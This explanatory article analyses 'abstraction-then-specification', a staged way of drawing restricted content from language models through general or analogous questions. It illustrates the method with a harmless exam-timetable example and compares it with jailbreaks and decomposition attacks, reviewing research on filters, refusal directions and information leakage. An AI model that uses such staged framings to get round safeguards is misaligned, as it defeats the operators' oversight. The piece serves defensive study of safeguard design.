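# Abstraction-then-specification: how staged, general questions can draw restricted technical content from language models

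## What is abstraction-then-specification?

Abstraction-then-specification is a two-step way of misusing a language model. A person first obtains a general description of how something works, or a description of something else with the same structure. In the specification step, the person applies that description to a concrete field in which the model would have refused a direct request. This step can happen in the same conversation or somewhere the model's operator cannot observe. The first question and its answer may both look entirely ordinary, which is a problem for any safeguard that checks requests or replies one at a time.

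### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by predicting one small piece at a time. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual stages of training in its guide to attacks on AI systems. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The model gains harmful abilities as well as useful ones. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. These later stages curb harmful abilities but do not necessarily remove them,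 and NIST notes that attackers may try to recover what the training has suppressed.

The later stages of training also teach models to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional version as a binary decision about the user's prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and decline if it is unsafe. This works well when people openly state a bad purpose, but less well when the purpose is unclear, because the training focuses much more on when to refuse than on what makes an answer unsafe. The model can then answer one prompt and refuse another that seeks identical information, because the wording differs.

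The difficulty is greatest with dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. A schedule of empty classrooms helps a caretaker plan the cleaning, but it also helps a pupil hide while skipping a lesson. In more serious fields, a broad overview is often harmless while full working instructions are dangerous. With a yes-or-no rule, policy writers must either block the whole subject or leave an opening for misuse.

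OpenAI's answer, built into GPT-5, was to shift attention from the request to the reply. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h × s*. A very helpful reply that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing. A cautious overview with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6, so training favours the overview when a full answer would be unsafe. The policy behind the safety score also changed. For requests that touch on wrongdoing, the test became whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and found that the newer method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this work in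 a broader move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, although its own method keeps the refusal boundary in place and tries to make the model's replies there more constructive.

Operators supplement a model's training with filters, usually separate classifiers that label text as acceptable or harmful. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. An exchange classifier reads both together, so it can judge the reply in light of the request. xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a typical combination of training to recognise and decline harmful requests, standing instructions that enforce a basic refusal policy, and input or output filters for a few of the gravest subjects. Several layers are better than one, but they may not be independent.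 NIST cautions that a detection system can fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

Refusal training and these filters are request-level safeguards when they evaluate one request or reply at a time. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it in later decisions.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past such protections. NIST defines it as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts intended to circumvent restrictions on what the model may output. Under this definition, whether abstraction-then-specification counts as a jailbreak depends on what the user intends.

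### A harmless case, and the two forms

Suppose a school tells its chatbot to refuse all requests for exam timetables because the deputy head wants to draw them up herself. A pupil asks for a timetable covering five exams, and the chatbot declines.

The pupil then asks a textbook question about five dots, with lines joining 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 1 to 3, 1 to 4 and 4 to 5. The pupil wants to know how to colour the dots, using as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Mathematicians call this graph colouring, and nothing in the chatbot's instructions forbids it. The chatbot replies that at least three colours are needed, because dots 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to one another. It colours 1 and 5 red, 2 and 4 blue, and 3 green.

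The dots now stand for the exams in art, biology, chemistry, drama and French, in that order. A line between two dots means that at least one pupil takes both exams, so they cannot run at the same hour. Each colour is an hour. Art and French go in the first hour, biology and drama in the second, and chemistry in the last. This gives the pupil the timetable that the chatbot had refused to make.

In the specification step, the pupil replaces the coloured dots with exams. The pupil can do this inside the conversation by typing in the names of the exams and asking the chatbot to rewrite its answer accordingly. The forbidden subject then appears in the school's record, in the last request and probably in the reply, so a safeguard has at least one chance to catch it. The pupil can also write the names in by hand, outside the conversation. The record then contains only a question about coloured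 dots and a correct answer, the same as if another pupil had asked for help with mathematics homework.

The chatbot supplied a method and a worked solution, but the pupil had to supply the list of clashes that determined which lines to draw, and had to know that timetables and coloured dots are the same problem. A timetable can be turned into an abstract problem and back without losing anything important because dots and lines can represent everything that matters about it. Many practical tasks have important details that can't be captured so completely.

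### How it differs from its neighbours

In a conventional jailbreak, the pupil would try to get the chatbot to print the timetable itself, perhaps by posing as the deputy head. If this worked, anyone who read the transcript could point to the reply that broke the rule. When the specification step happens inside the conversation, the outcome is much the same and easily fits NIST's definition. When that step happens outside the conversation, the definition is harder to apply, because the pupil means to get round the restriction, but the restriction applied to outputs and every output complied with it. This would probably count as a jailbreak under a definition based on intent, but not under one that requires a forbidden reply.

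In gradual escalation, by contrast, the pupil might ask which exams the school holds, then which of them tend to clash, then for a sample timetable for an imaginary school, and finally for the real one. Each request goes a little further than the last, but all of them concern exams, and someone reading the whole conversation could see where it was heading. Abstraction-then-specification starts entirely outside the field. It may enter the field in a single step at the end or, as far as the record shows, never enter it.

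The most similar technique is the decomposition attack, which splits a refused task into questions that the model answers separately and then combines the answers. Our pupil could ask in one chat when the hall is free, in another which subjects share pupils, and in a third whether art and French could be placed side by side, then assemble the timetable from the replies. Those questions are narrow, but they are all concrete and about the school. Decomposition divides the task into parts, whereas abstraction separates the task's structure from its particulars, and a single answer can give the whole structure.

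One can reasonably treat abstraction-then-specification as a form of decomposition, with the general description as one component and the particulars as the others. The fit is closest when the person gets both from the model in separate questions. It is weaker when the person already has the particulars and needs only one general answer, because there is then very little to combine. Experiments on decomposition therefore provide only indirect evidence about abstraction-then-specification, and that evidence is more reliable in the first case than in the second.

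### An ordinary way to think

This is a puzzle because general questions are common and ordinary. The mathematician George Pólya, who wrote about problem solving, treated generalising and specialising as everyday tools. Generalising means moving from a set of objects to a larger set that contains it, such as from triangles to all polygons. Specialising means moving from a set to a smaller one within it, such as from polygons to regular polygons, and then to equilateral triangles.

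Pólya liked to illustrate generalisation and specialisation together with a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that goes back to Euclid. For a right-angled triangle with longest side *a* and shorter sides *b* and *c*, the theorem states that *a² = b² + c²*, where each term is the area of a square drawn on that side. The general version replaces the squares with any three figures of the same shape, scaled to fit the sides. Their areas are *λa²*, *λb²* and *λc²*, where *λ* depends only on the shape, so the claim becomes *λa² = λb² + λc²*. Dividing by *λ* gives back the original, so proving the claim for any one shape proves it for all of them. A convenient shape is the triangle itself. A perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side cuts it into two smaller triangles, each with the same shape as the whole. The whole triangle stands on side *a* and the two pieces stand on *b* and *c*. The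 areas of the pieces add up to the area of the whole, which proves the claim for this shape and therefore for squares. The proof moves from squares to a more general statement and then to a different special case, much as the pupil did with the dots.

Analogy is the other way to leave a field and come back to it. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner treats a subject as a set of objects with attributes, which belong to one object at a time, and relations, which hold between two or more. An analogy carries relations from a familiar subject to a new one and leaves most of the attributes behind. For example, people who hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

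Not all relations carry over either. The relation "more massive than" carries over from the sun and a planet to the nucleus and an electron, but "hotter than" does not. Gentner argues that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another, so changing one changes the rest, while temperature plays no part in that system.

Gentner separates analogy from the use of an abstraction. A teacher who introduces the atom as a central force system starts with only a central object and a peripheral one, so pupils don't have to discard details such as the sun's colour and heat, as they would in an analogy with the solar system. The difference is one of degree, since an analogy becomes more like a general law as its objects become less particular. The definition of abstraction-then-specification covers both. The pupil's dots were an abstraction.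 A question about colouring a map so that neighbouring countries never match would have been an analogy, because the pupil would have had to ignore the names and coastlines of real countries. It could have led to the same timetable.

People are better at using such parallels than at noticing them. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants argued a point by comparing a situation with something else, and researchers checked whether they used a matching popular film they had seen. 70% used the film when it resembled the situation on the surface, compared with 30% when the surface differed and mainly the underlying structure matched. Experts do better in their own subjects. This makes misuse harder for the people who know least, at least in the outside form, where the person alone must recognise that the general answer fits. According to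 Gentner, comparison also makes the shared structure easier to see and can leave it in memory as a schema for the next case, which is one reason teachers use it.

Users of language models have adopted the same habit on purpose. *Take a Step Back* (2023) introduced a prompting method in which the model first works out the principle or broader concept behind a question and then answers the question. For a problem about the pressure in a bicycle tyre, the model would state the relevant gas law before putting in the numbers. The method improved the performance of models at the time on tests of factual questions, common sense and specialist reasoning. Its inventors suspected that abstraction helped the models reason better and make fewer things up.

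Students, programmers and teachers routinely ask for the general principle, often because somebody taught them to. A safeguard that treated generality itself as a warning sign would mostly flag these people.

### What researchers have tested

Little has been published on this variant. *Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models* reports an average attack success rate of 93.3% across six models in 2025 tests with analogous framings. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Content Concretization* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) offers a looser parallel. Its success rate on 350 cybersecurity prompts rose from 7% to 62%, but the prompts were malicious from the start and the rise came with three rounds of refining the answers, so it does not measure the effect of an abstract framing.

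Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model gives a reply that graders judge harmful. It is useful for comparing safeguards, but it has two limits here. First, a harmful reply in a test does not establish misuse uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the protected model than without it. Second, the rate counts only attempts that produce a harmful reply. When the specification step happens outside the model's view, there is no such reply, so an attempt that gave the person everything they wanted would count as a failure. The high figures are therefore evidence about the form in which the harmful content finally appears in the model's own output, and almost no evidence about the form in which specification happens elsewhere.

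There is less direct evidence on abstraction-then-specification than on decomposition attacks, where experiments have measured how much staged questions help someone who would otherwise be refused. Most estimates of how well abstraction-then-specification works therefore have to extrapolate from those experiments. The extrapolation is least reliable when someone asks the model a single general question and works out the rest without it.

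## Why can an abstract request pass a filter, and what does the abstraction lose?

A filter can judge a single request by its wording, topic, apparent purpose and level of operational detail. The pupil's question about coloured dots provides almost no useful signal on any of these. Two explanations for why such a request gets through call for different remedies. According to the narrow-training explanation, the harm is detectable in the request, but the safeguard was trained to recognise it only in familiar forms, so a better classifier would catch it. According to the ambiguity explanation, harmless and harmful users send the same words, so no classifier that sees only those words could tell the users apart.

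### What a filter decides on

The instructions that developers give to classifiers show how much the judgement depends on the text of the request. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), one set of instructions tells the classifier to label a prompt harmful if it tries to extract private information, generate misleading content, create abusive content or enable malicious activity. The classifier must label any "legitimate, benign request" safe, and it must answer in one word. In another version, the classifier first writes a sentence about what the user is really trying to achieve. For the dots, it could reasonably write that the user wants help with a maths exercise, which would be true of nearly everyone who sent the question.

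OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 focuses on the reply, so it gives more weight to operational detail. Yuan and colleagues list procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing among the kinds of help it restricts. If the user openly intends harm, the model should still decline, even when the information is general enough to pass. So the school's chatbot would have grounds to refuse the dots question if the pupil first announced a plan to get round the deputy head.

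If a pupil says nothing of the kind, the filter has only a request in the vocabulary of a maths exercise, on an unrestricted topic, with no detail about the school and homework as its most likely purpose. An exchange classifier does no better, because the reply is also about dots.

### When safety training covers too little

The narrow-training explanation goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. Models learn from a much larger and more varied body of text in pre-training than in safety training, so they gain abilities that safety training never touches. A model may therefore be able to follow an unusual request without tending to refuse it. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation and distinguished it from competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to be safe. Attacks based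 on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, but the remedy Wei and colleagues proposed, "safety-capability parity", still matters. It means that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Later researchers looked inside the models, at the long lists of numbers that represent text. They can search for a direction in these numbers that tracks a concept, then push the numbers along it (called steering) and see how the model's answer changes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. At the end of the user's instruction, the numbers for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the formatting that follows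 the instruction, the numbers for requests clustered by whether the model would refuse.

To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong, so the model could still represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

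A filter can use the harmfulness signal instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces Latent Guard, a detector built from that signal. In a test on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it classified 75% correctly with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained classifier. In a forum summary of the paper, the researchers add that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Latent Guard may therefore not carry over well to new subjects, such as a question about coloured dots, which belongs to no category of risk.

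In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested the narrow-training explanation by changing only the grammar of requests. They took 100 harmful requests written as commands, restated each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning, and tried them on 16 models. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries produced a harmful reply. The most effective form for each model raised the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points. However, a simple detector trained only on commands could still recognise harm inside the models about equally well in every form, with around 70% accuracy.

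To find the cause, Klerings and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with commands in a small version of Google's Gemma 2. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered in another grammatical form. Strengthening random features produced refusals only 18% of the time. They also found that commands were heavily over-represented in three public sets of training data. Training on more varied grammar cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8% without damaging the model's general abilities. This is good evidence that better training can close a gap when the request itself is harmful and only its form is new.

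Refusal may depend on only a small part of what a model represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. Its representation of moral content formed during pre-training, while its refusal mechanism formed almost entirely afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's internal activity between matched requests and found that refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, while the model's judgements of whether something was right or wrong drew on much more. But this causal result comes from one small model and 42 pairs of requests. In a similar check on Llama 3.1, refusal appeared to draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 was inconclusive.

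These experiments all used requests that contained the harm, not abstract ones, and tested whether refusal would respond to it. The question about dots contains no harm for the model to represent, so even a perfect detector of the model's internal harm signal should let it through.

### When the request is truly ambiguous

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that there is a large grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. A safeguard can try to infer both from the conversation, but the user can lie. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty in computer security, where the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it. OpenAI responded with a pilot scheme that ties access to stronger capabilities to the user's identity.

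No request-level classifier can solve the pure form of this problem, because it computes its score from the text. Suppose 1,000 pupils send the dots question, word for word, and one of them wants a forbidden timetable. All 1,000 get the same score, so the chatbot must refuse everyone or answer everyone. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, is exactly 0.5 if ties count as half. This is no better than guessing, and neither a larger classifier nor better training data would improve it.

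Whether to refuse everyone depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *H* the damage each of them would do, and *C* the harm done by refusing a harmless sender. If refusal prevents the damage, it is worthwhile when *pH > (1 − p)C*. With *p* = 1/1,000, the damage from the forbidden timetable would have to be more than 999 times the harm of refusing a homework question. In a dangerous field *H* may well be that large, so a developer can reasonably refuse some ambiguous requests. Abstraction weakens the case for refusal. Everyone who studies graph colouring asks about dots, so *p* is much smaller, and refusal prevents less damage because the answer is in ordinary textbooks. "Harmless" is then the correct label for the request, even though one of its senders means to break the rule.

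Identity checks help with only part of this problem. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and asking users for credentials before showing them sensitive outputs. This could work against a decomposition attack whose questions are concrete and recognisably sensitive. But a general answer about graph colouring would fall into an open category, so the system would not ask for credentials.

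Real safeguards fail in both ways. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined cases where models had given unsafe replies to dual-use prompts. They showed each model the prompt again, without its reply, and asked whether the prompt deserved a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. If the model chose a full answer, it had apparently not recognised the risk; if it chose a limited answer or a refusal, it could recognise the risk but had not acted on it. Both failures were common, and the balance varied between models. GPT-5.4 more often recognised the risk and failed to act. Ambiguity cannot explain that failure, because the prompt contained enough information for the model to judge it correctly.

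Uppaal and colleagues also gave models five wordings of each dual-use request. On average, 53% of these sets of five received only safe replies, 21% received only unsafe ones, and 25% received a mixture. The rewordings preserved the meaning and ambiguity, so the mixed results suggest that wording matters more than it should. Some of the variation may be chance, because many of the models generated replies with some randomness.

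One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask whether a careful expert who saw only the request would have grounds for suspicion. The expert would if the question were thinly disguised and kept telltale features of the restricted field, and in that case better training should help. A textbook question about dots would give neither the expert nor the filter grounds for suspicion. When the specification step happens inside the conversation, it reveals the field, so a failure at that point, as in the tests of analogy-based jailbreaks, usually reflects inadequate training. Ambiguity is the better explanation when that step happens elsewhere, and improving a request-level safeguard will then do little.

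### Does the missing detail have to come back?

A serious objection to this concern is that the abstract question does no damage on its own. If an abstract answer leaves out the details that matter, it helps very little, and anyone who needs them has to ask at the specification step, where a filter can check the request.

A formal definition shows how much an abstract or parallel answer can leave out. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of matched science problems, defines when two problems *q* and *q′* from different fields are isomorphic, or the same in structure. The sets of knowledge they require, *K(q)* and *K(q′)*, must have nothing in common, but there must be a one-to-one correspondence *φ* between them. Replacing every item *k* in the solution to *q* with *φ(k)* must then give the solution to *q′*. The solution to *q* therefore provides the whole procedure for *q′* but none of the field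 knowledge, and somebody has to supply the correspondence. The benchmark is limited to problems of three to five steps, for which exact matches were practical to verify.

Longer tasks have more places where the abstract question can fail to match the real one. The pupil's dots show which exams clash, but the school hall may seat only 100, and some pupils may need extra time. The pupil could include the seating limit by giving each dot a size and capping the total for each colour. The pupil could not include a rule that only the deputy head knows, such as that the caretaker locks the hall on Wednesday afternoons. A correct answer to the abstract question can therefore still produce a timetable that doesn't work.

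General answers are not always harmless. Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' replies to dual-use prompts and used an automated grader to judge their safety. It rated 58.14% of the high-level answers that stayed on the original topic as unsafe, compared with 18.65% of the replies that turned the request into a safer task. High-level answers could still reveal mechanisms and weak points. A partial answer can also make someone more confident in a forbidden answer, and impermissible information leakage measures that increase in confidence.

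The 58% figure for high-level answers is higher than the 52.06% for direct answers, which is odd if generality makes an answer safer. Perhaps models gave high-level answers to the riskiest prompts, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of generality. The grader also disagreed with human raters more on dual-use prompts than on clearly benign or malicious ones. All these answers stayed on a risky topic, whereas an answer about coloured dots is not about that topic at all. The finding is a reason not to assume that an overview is safe, but it does not measure how dangerous structural descriptions are.

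The main reply to the objection is that the filter may not get a second chance, because the details need not pass through it. The pupil can write in the exam names by hand, look up the seating limit in the school handbook, or take the general answer to another chatbot.

It still has some force, because anyone who works outside the conversation needs skill of their own. They have to recognise that the general answer fits, decide what to put in each place, and notice where it doesn't fit. For five exams, this takes a pencil and a list of clashes. A task that depends on practical experience could require most of the knowledge the person hoped to get from the model. Misuse uplift is therefore likely to be greatest for people who know the field well enough to use a general answer but lack the general method. Complete beginners cannot do the specification, and experts may not need the help. This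 is an inference from how the technique works, and the size of the middle group probably varies a great deal between fields.

### How much quality does a jailbreak cost?

A model can answer a restricted request without answering it well. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success and did not score its accuracy, although they thought the replies often looked informative. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much accuracy is lost when a model is jailbroken.

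Harmful answers are hard to check, and researchers rarely have an unrestricted model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using maths and biology questions with known answers and making models refuse them, in some cases with a standing instruction and in others by further training. For one commercial model, they reworded maths problems with alarming vocabulary to trigger the model's own safeguards. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak across five sets of questions and checked whether the answers were right.

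The jailbreak tax is *(B − J)/B*, where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the accuracy of the replies that get past the refusal. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally answered about 94% of a set of school maths problems correctly. One jailbreak had a 91% tax on those problems, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%, while some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy.

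The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. It was not smaller for larger models or greater on harder maths problems. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the jailbreaks got past the safeguards more than 99% of the time, and accuracy in these tests fell by up to 26%. A high attack success rate can therefore overstate how useful the answers are.

One of the study's controls comes a little closer to abstraction. To check that rewording had not spoiled the maths problems, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote them again, replacing the alarming words with mythical creatures and magic potions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.1% on the original school problems and 52.0% on the rewritten set. The unfamiliar setting may have confused the model, but two rounds of rewriting may also have damaged some questions, and the two sets were not perfectly matched. The gap shows that changing a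 problem's subject while keeping its structure is difficult, whether the difficulty lies in rewriting the problem or in solving it.

More recent models lose less accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. This contradicts the earlier finding that more capable models lose just as much. The method may explain part of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

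The loss was greater on questions that demanded more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, the loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a developer's argument that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making it much worse.

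Neither study tested abstraction-then-specification, which probably loses accuracy at a different stage. Many jailbreaks clutter or distort the question the model has to answer, but a general question can be clear, so the model can probably answer it as well as it normally would. Accuracy is at risk when someone converts the real problem into a general one and when they convert the solution back.

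### How reliably can models carry structure across?

If a model does the converting, the outcome depends on how well it handles analogies, which researchers have disputed for years. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, recount how Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. When Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, GPT models did much worse while people did about as well as before, which suggested that the models had relied on the familiar letter order.

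Long and colleagues repeated the scrambled-alphabet test on newer models. Each model had to infer a rule from an example and apply it to new letters. In a made-up alphabet that runs m, q, a, t, z, for instance, the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" turns "m q a" into "m q t". GPT-5.4 solved 99.17% of the problems that used neighbouring letters and 97.33% of those that used every second letter. Kimi-K3 scored 90.50% and 85.33%. GLM-5.3 dropped from 58.67% to 29.50%, below the 51.5% that people had scored on the every-second-letter problems in an earlier study. The best models can now apply a short, explicit rule to unfamiliar symbols almost perfectly. The test used only one scrambled alphabet and six simple rules, so it provides little evidence about long or messy tasks.

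There is some evidence of how models do this. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 300 block-stacking puzzles, each in 15 versions with different, misleading names. As the models reasoned, their internal representations came to depend less on the names and more on the structure. The models could still work effectively when researchers replaced the representations specific to one naming with averages over many namings.

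Finding the right structure is harder than applying one that is already given. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of stories in which models did well when analogous stories were also similar on the surface, but struggled when they weren't. Gentner's film experiment showed the same weakness in people. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that models often represent a relation but fail to use it. Researchers took analogies that models had got wrong and replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the models had got right. This changed the models' behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases.

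Skill at solving problems is also a surprisingly poor predictor of skill at generalising from them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), two models differed by 1.4 percentage points when they solved school maths problems directly, but by 15.0 points when they had to produce a general formula and apply it to a changed problem. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 2.3% on such transfers when the numbers went well beyond their original range. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and GPT-5.4's letter-string scores suggest that current models would do better, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

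Even when a model restates a result at the right level, it may drop a condition that makes the result true. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) tested this in mathematics with vector spaces and modules. The numbers in a vector space always form a field, a system where one can divide by anything except zero. Modules generalize vector spaces by also allowing systems where division may fail, so a result about vector spaces may be false for modules unless the restatement says that the numbers form a field. One of the models tested included this condition in only 4.4% of the restatements that needed it but in 82.2% of those that did not, apparently because it was copying the usual wording of each branch of mathematics.

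A lost condition is dangerous to the person relying on the answer because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The textbook method for colouring dots puts no limit on how many exams can share an hour. A teacher who knows the hall would notice the problem, but an inexperienced pupil might not notice until more than 100 people turned up for the same session. Better models could reduce these errors and the skill needed for the specification step. But to get that help, the pupil has to tell a model about the exams and the hall, which gives whoever runs that model a request that names the subject.

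## How can answers that are each allowed add up to a forbidden one?

Designers of secure databases faced this problem long before language models. A database can refuse every question about a protected record and still answer enough permitted questions for someone to work out what the record contains. The methods developed in response give AI researchers a way to measure what a set of harmless-looking answers reveals. They also show that preventing such leaks involves trade-offs.

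### The same problem in databases

*NCSC Technical Report*, a US government guide from the 1990s by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, describes two related problems. In an inference problem, users deduce restricted information from information they may see. In an aggregation problem, a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the complete book is classified. Neither problem requires anyone to break through a security mechanism, because the leak comes from the meaning of the information. The guide lists analogy as one way to draw such inferences. Someone uses the known properties of one thing to infer those of another, as when the pupil gets an exam timetable from a question about colouring maps.

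*Secure Databases* (1979) describes the problem using two sets: everything the user knows, including facts from outside the database, and everything the user must not know. Each answer enlarges the first set, and security fails as soon as the two overlap. A rule that checks only the latest question cannot detect how close the sets are to overlapping.

One early safeguard for databases was to refuse statistics about very small groups. Suppose a school lets staff ask for the total library fines of any group of at least ten pupils. The 30 pupils in one class owe £62, and the 29 who don't play the tuba owe £57. The only tuba player must therefore owe £5, a figure the database would have refused to give directly. *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that people could almost always get round this kind of rule by combining permitted questions. *Inference Controls for Statistical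 Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, explains that harmless-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, so enough of these statistics together can expose one person's data.

In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning treat inference controls as separate safeguards from access controls, which limit who may read which data. Denning also proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the group being asked about, so that a questioner could not control whose records went into it. The relative error shrinks as the group grows, so statistics about large groups stay useful while individuals become harder to expose.

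Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, turned this use of randomness into a guarantee. A randomised way of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in only one person's record, no set of possible outputs is more than *e^ε* times as likely with one as with the other. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an answer reveals very little about whether any one person is in the data. These limits add up over repeated questions, so ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined limit of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. Whoever runs the database must therefore set a limit for all the answers together.

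### Wanting an output and wanting an answer

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and three later co-authors had already applied this reasoning to language models. They argued that people can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones and that developers should treat this as a computer security problem. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues developed the idea into a formal framework with two kinds of adversary.

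A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden replies, and the adversary scores 1 if the model gives one of them and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the adversary scores 0 on every request. Attack success rate measures this kind of failure. Ordinary jailbreaks fit this description, and so does gradual escalation, because it still ends with a reply that an output filter could block.

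An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the model states it. The adversary starts with some belief about the answer, then asks the model a series of questions. The adversary's score depends on how far that belief has moved towards a forbidden answer by the end.

If the pupil with the coloured dots writes in the exam names by hand, a test for security adversaries records no failure. A test for inferential adversaries would compare what the pupil knew about the timetable before and after, and record a large gain. Glukhov and colleagues tested their framework on decomposition attacks and a conventional jailbreak. They did not test it on abstraction-then-specification, but their definitions cover that method too, because the definitions do not restrict how the questions relate to the forbidden one.

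### Measuring the leak

Impermissible information leakage compares someone's belief in the correct forbidden answer before and after the model's replies:

*leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)*

Here *p_before* and *p_after* are the probabilities the person gives to that answer. Because the formula includes the starting belief, it measures only what the model added. The score is zero for someone who was already certain and negative for someone the replies mislead.

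The logarithm alone, a more familiar measure, depends only on the ratio between the two beliefs. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so each would score about 3.17 bits, although the second person still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by the final belief reduces the second score to about 0.03 and the first only to about 2.85, so high scores go to people who end up fairly sure of the right answer.

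Suppose a school hides a prize in one of 16 lockers, chosen at random, each with its own code, and tells its chatbot not to reveal the winning code. The chatbot still answers questions about whether the locker is upstairs or downstairs, in the north or south corridor, in the top or bottom row, and behind a blue or green door. Each answer halves the possibilities.

| Answers received | Codes still possible | Belief in the right code | Leakage so far, in bits | Added by the latest answer |
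|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

After three answers, for instance, the calculation is 1/2 × log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/16) = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 bits. The last answer completes the secret, even though the first looks negligible.

The last question was no more dangerous than the other three, because the pupil could have asked the four in any order and whichever came last would have added 2.5 bits. Without the weight, every answer would have added one bit. The steep rise comes from multiplying by the final belief, which reflects how little use a half-finished search is to someone who wants the prize. A safeguard that scored each of the four answers separately, as if the pupil had asked nothing before, would find 0.125 bits every time, for a total of 0.5 bits, an eighth of what the pupil actually gained.

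### An early test on small models

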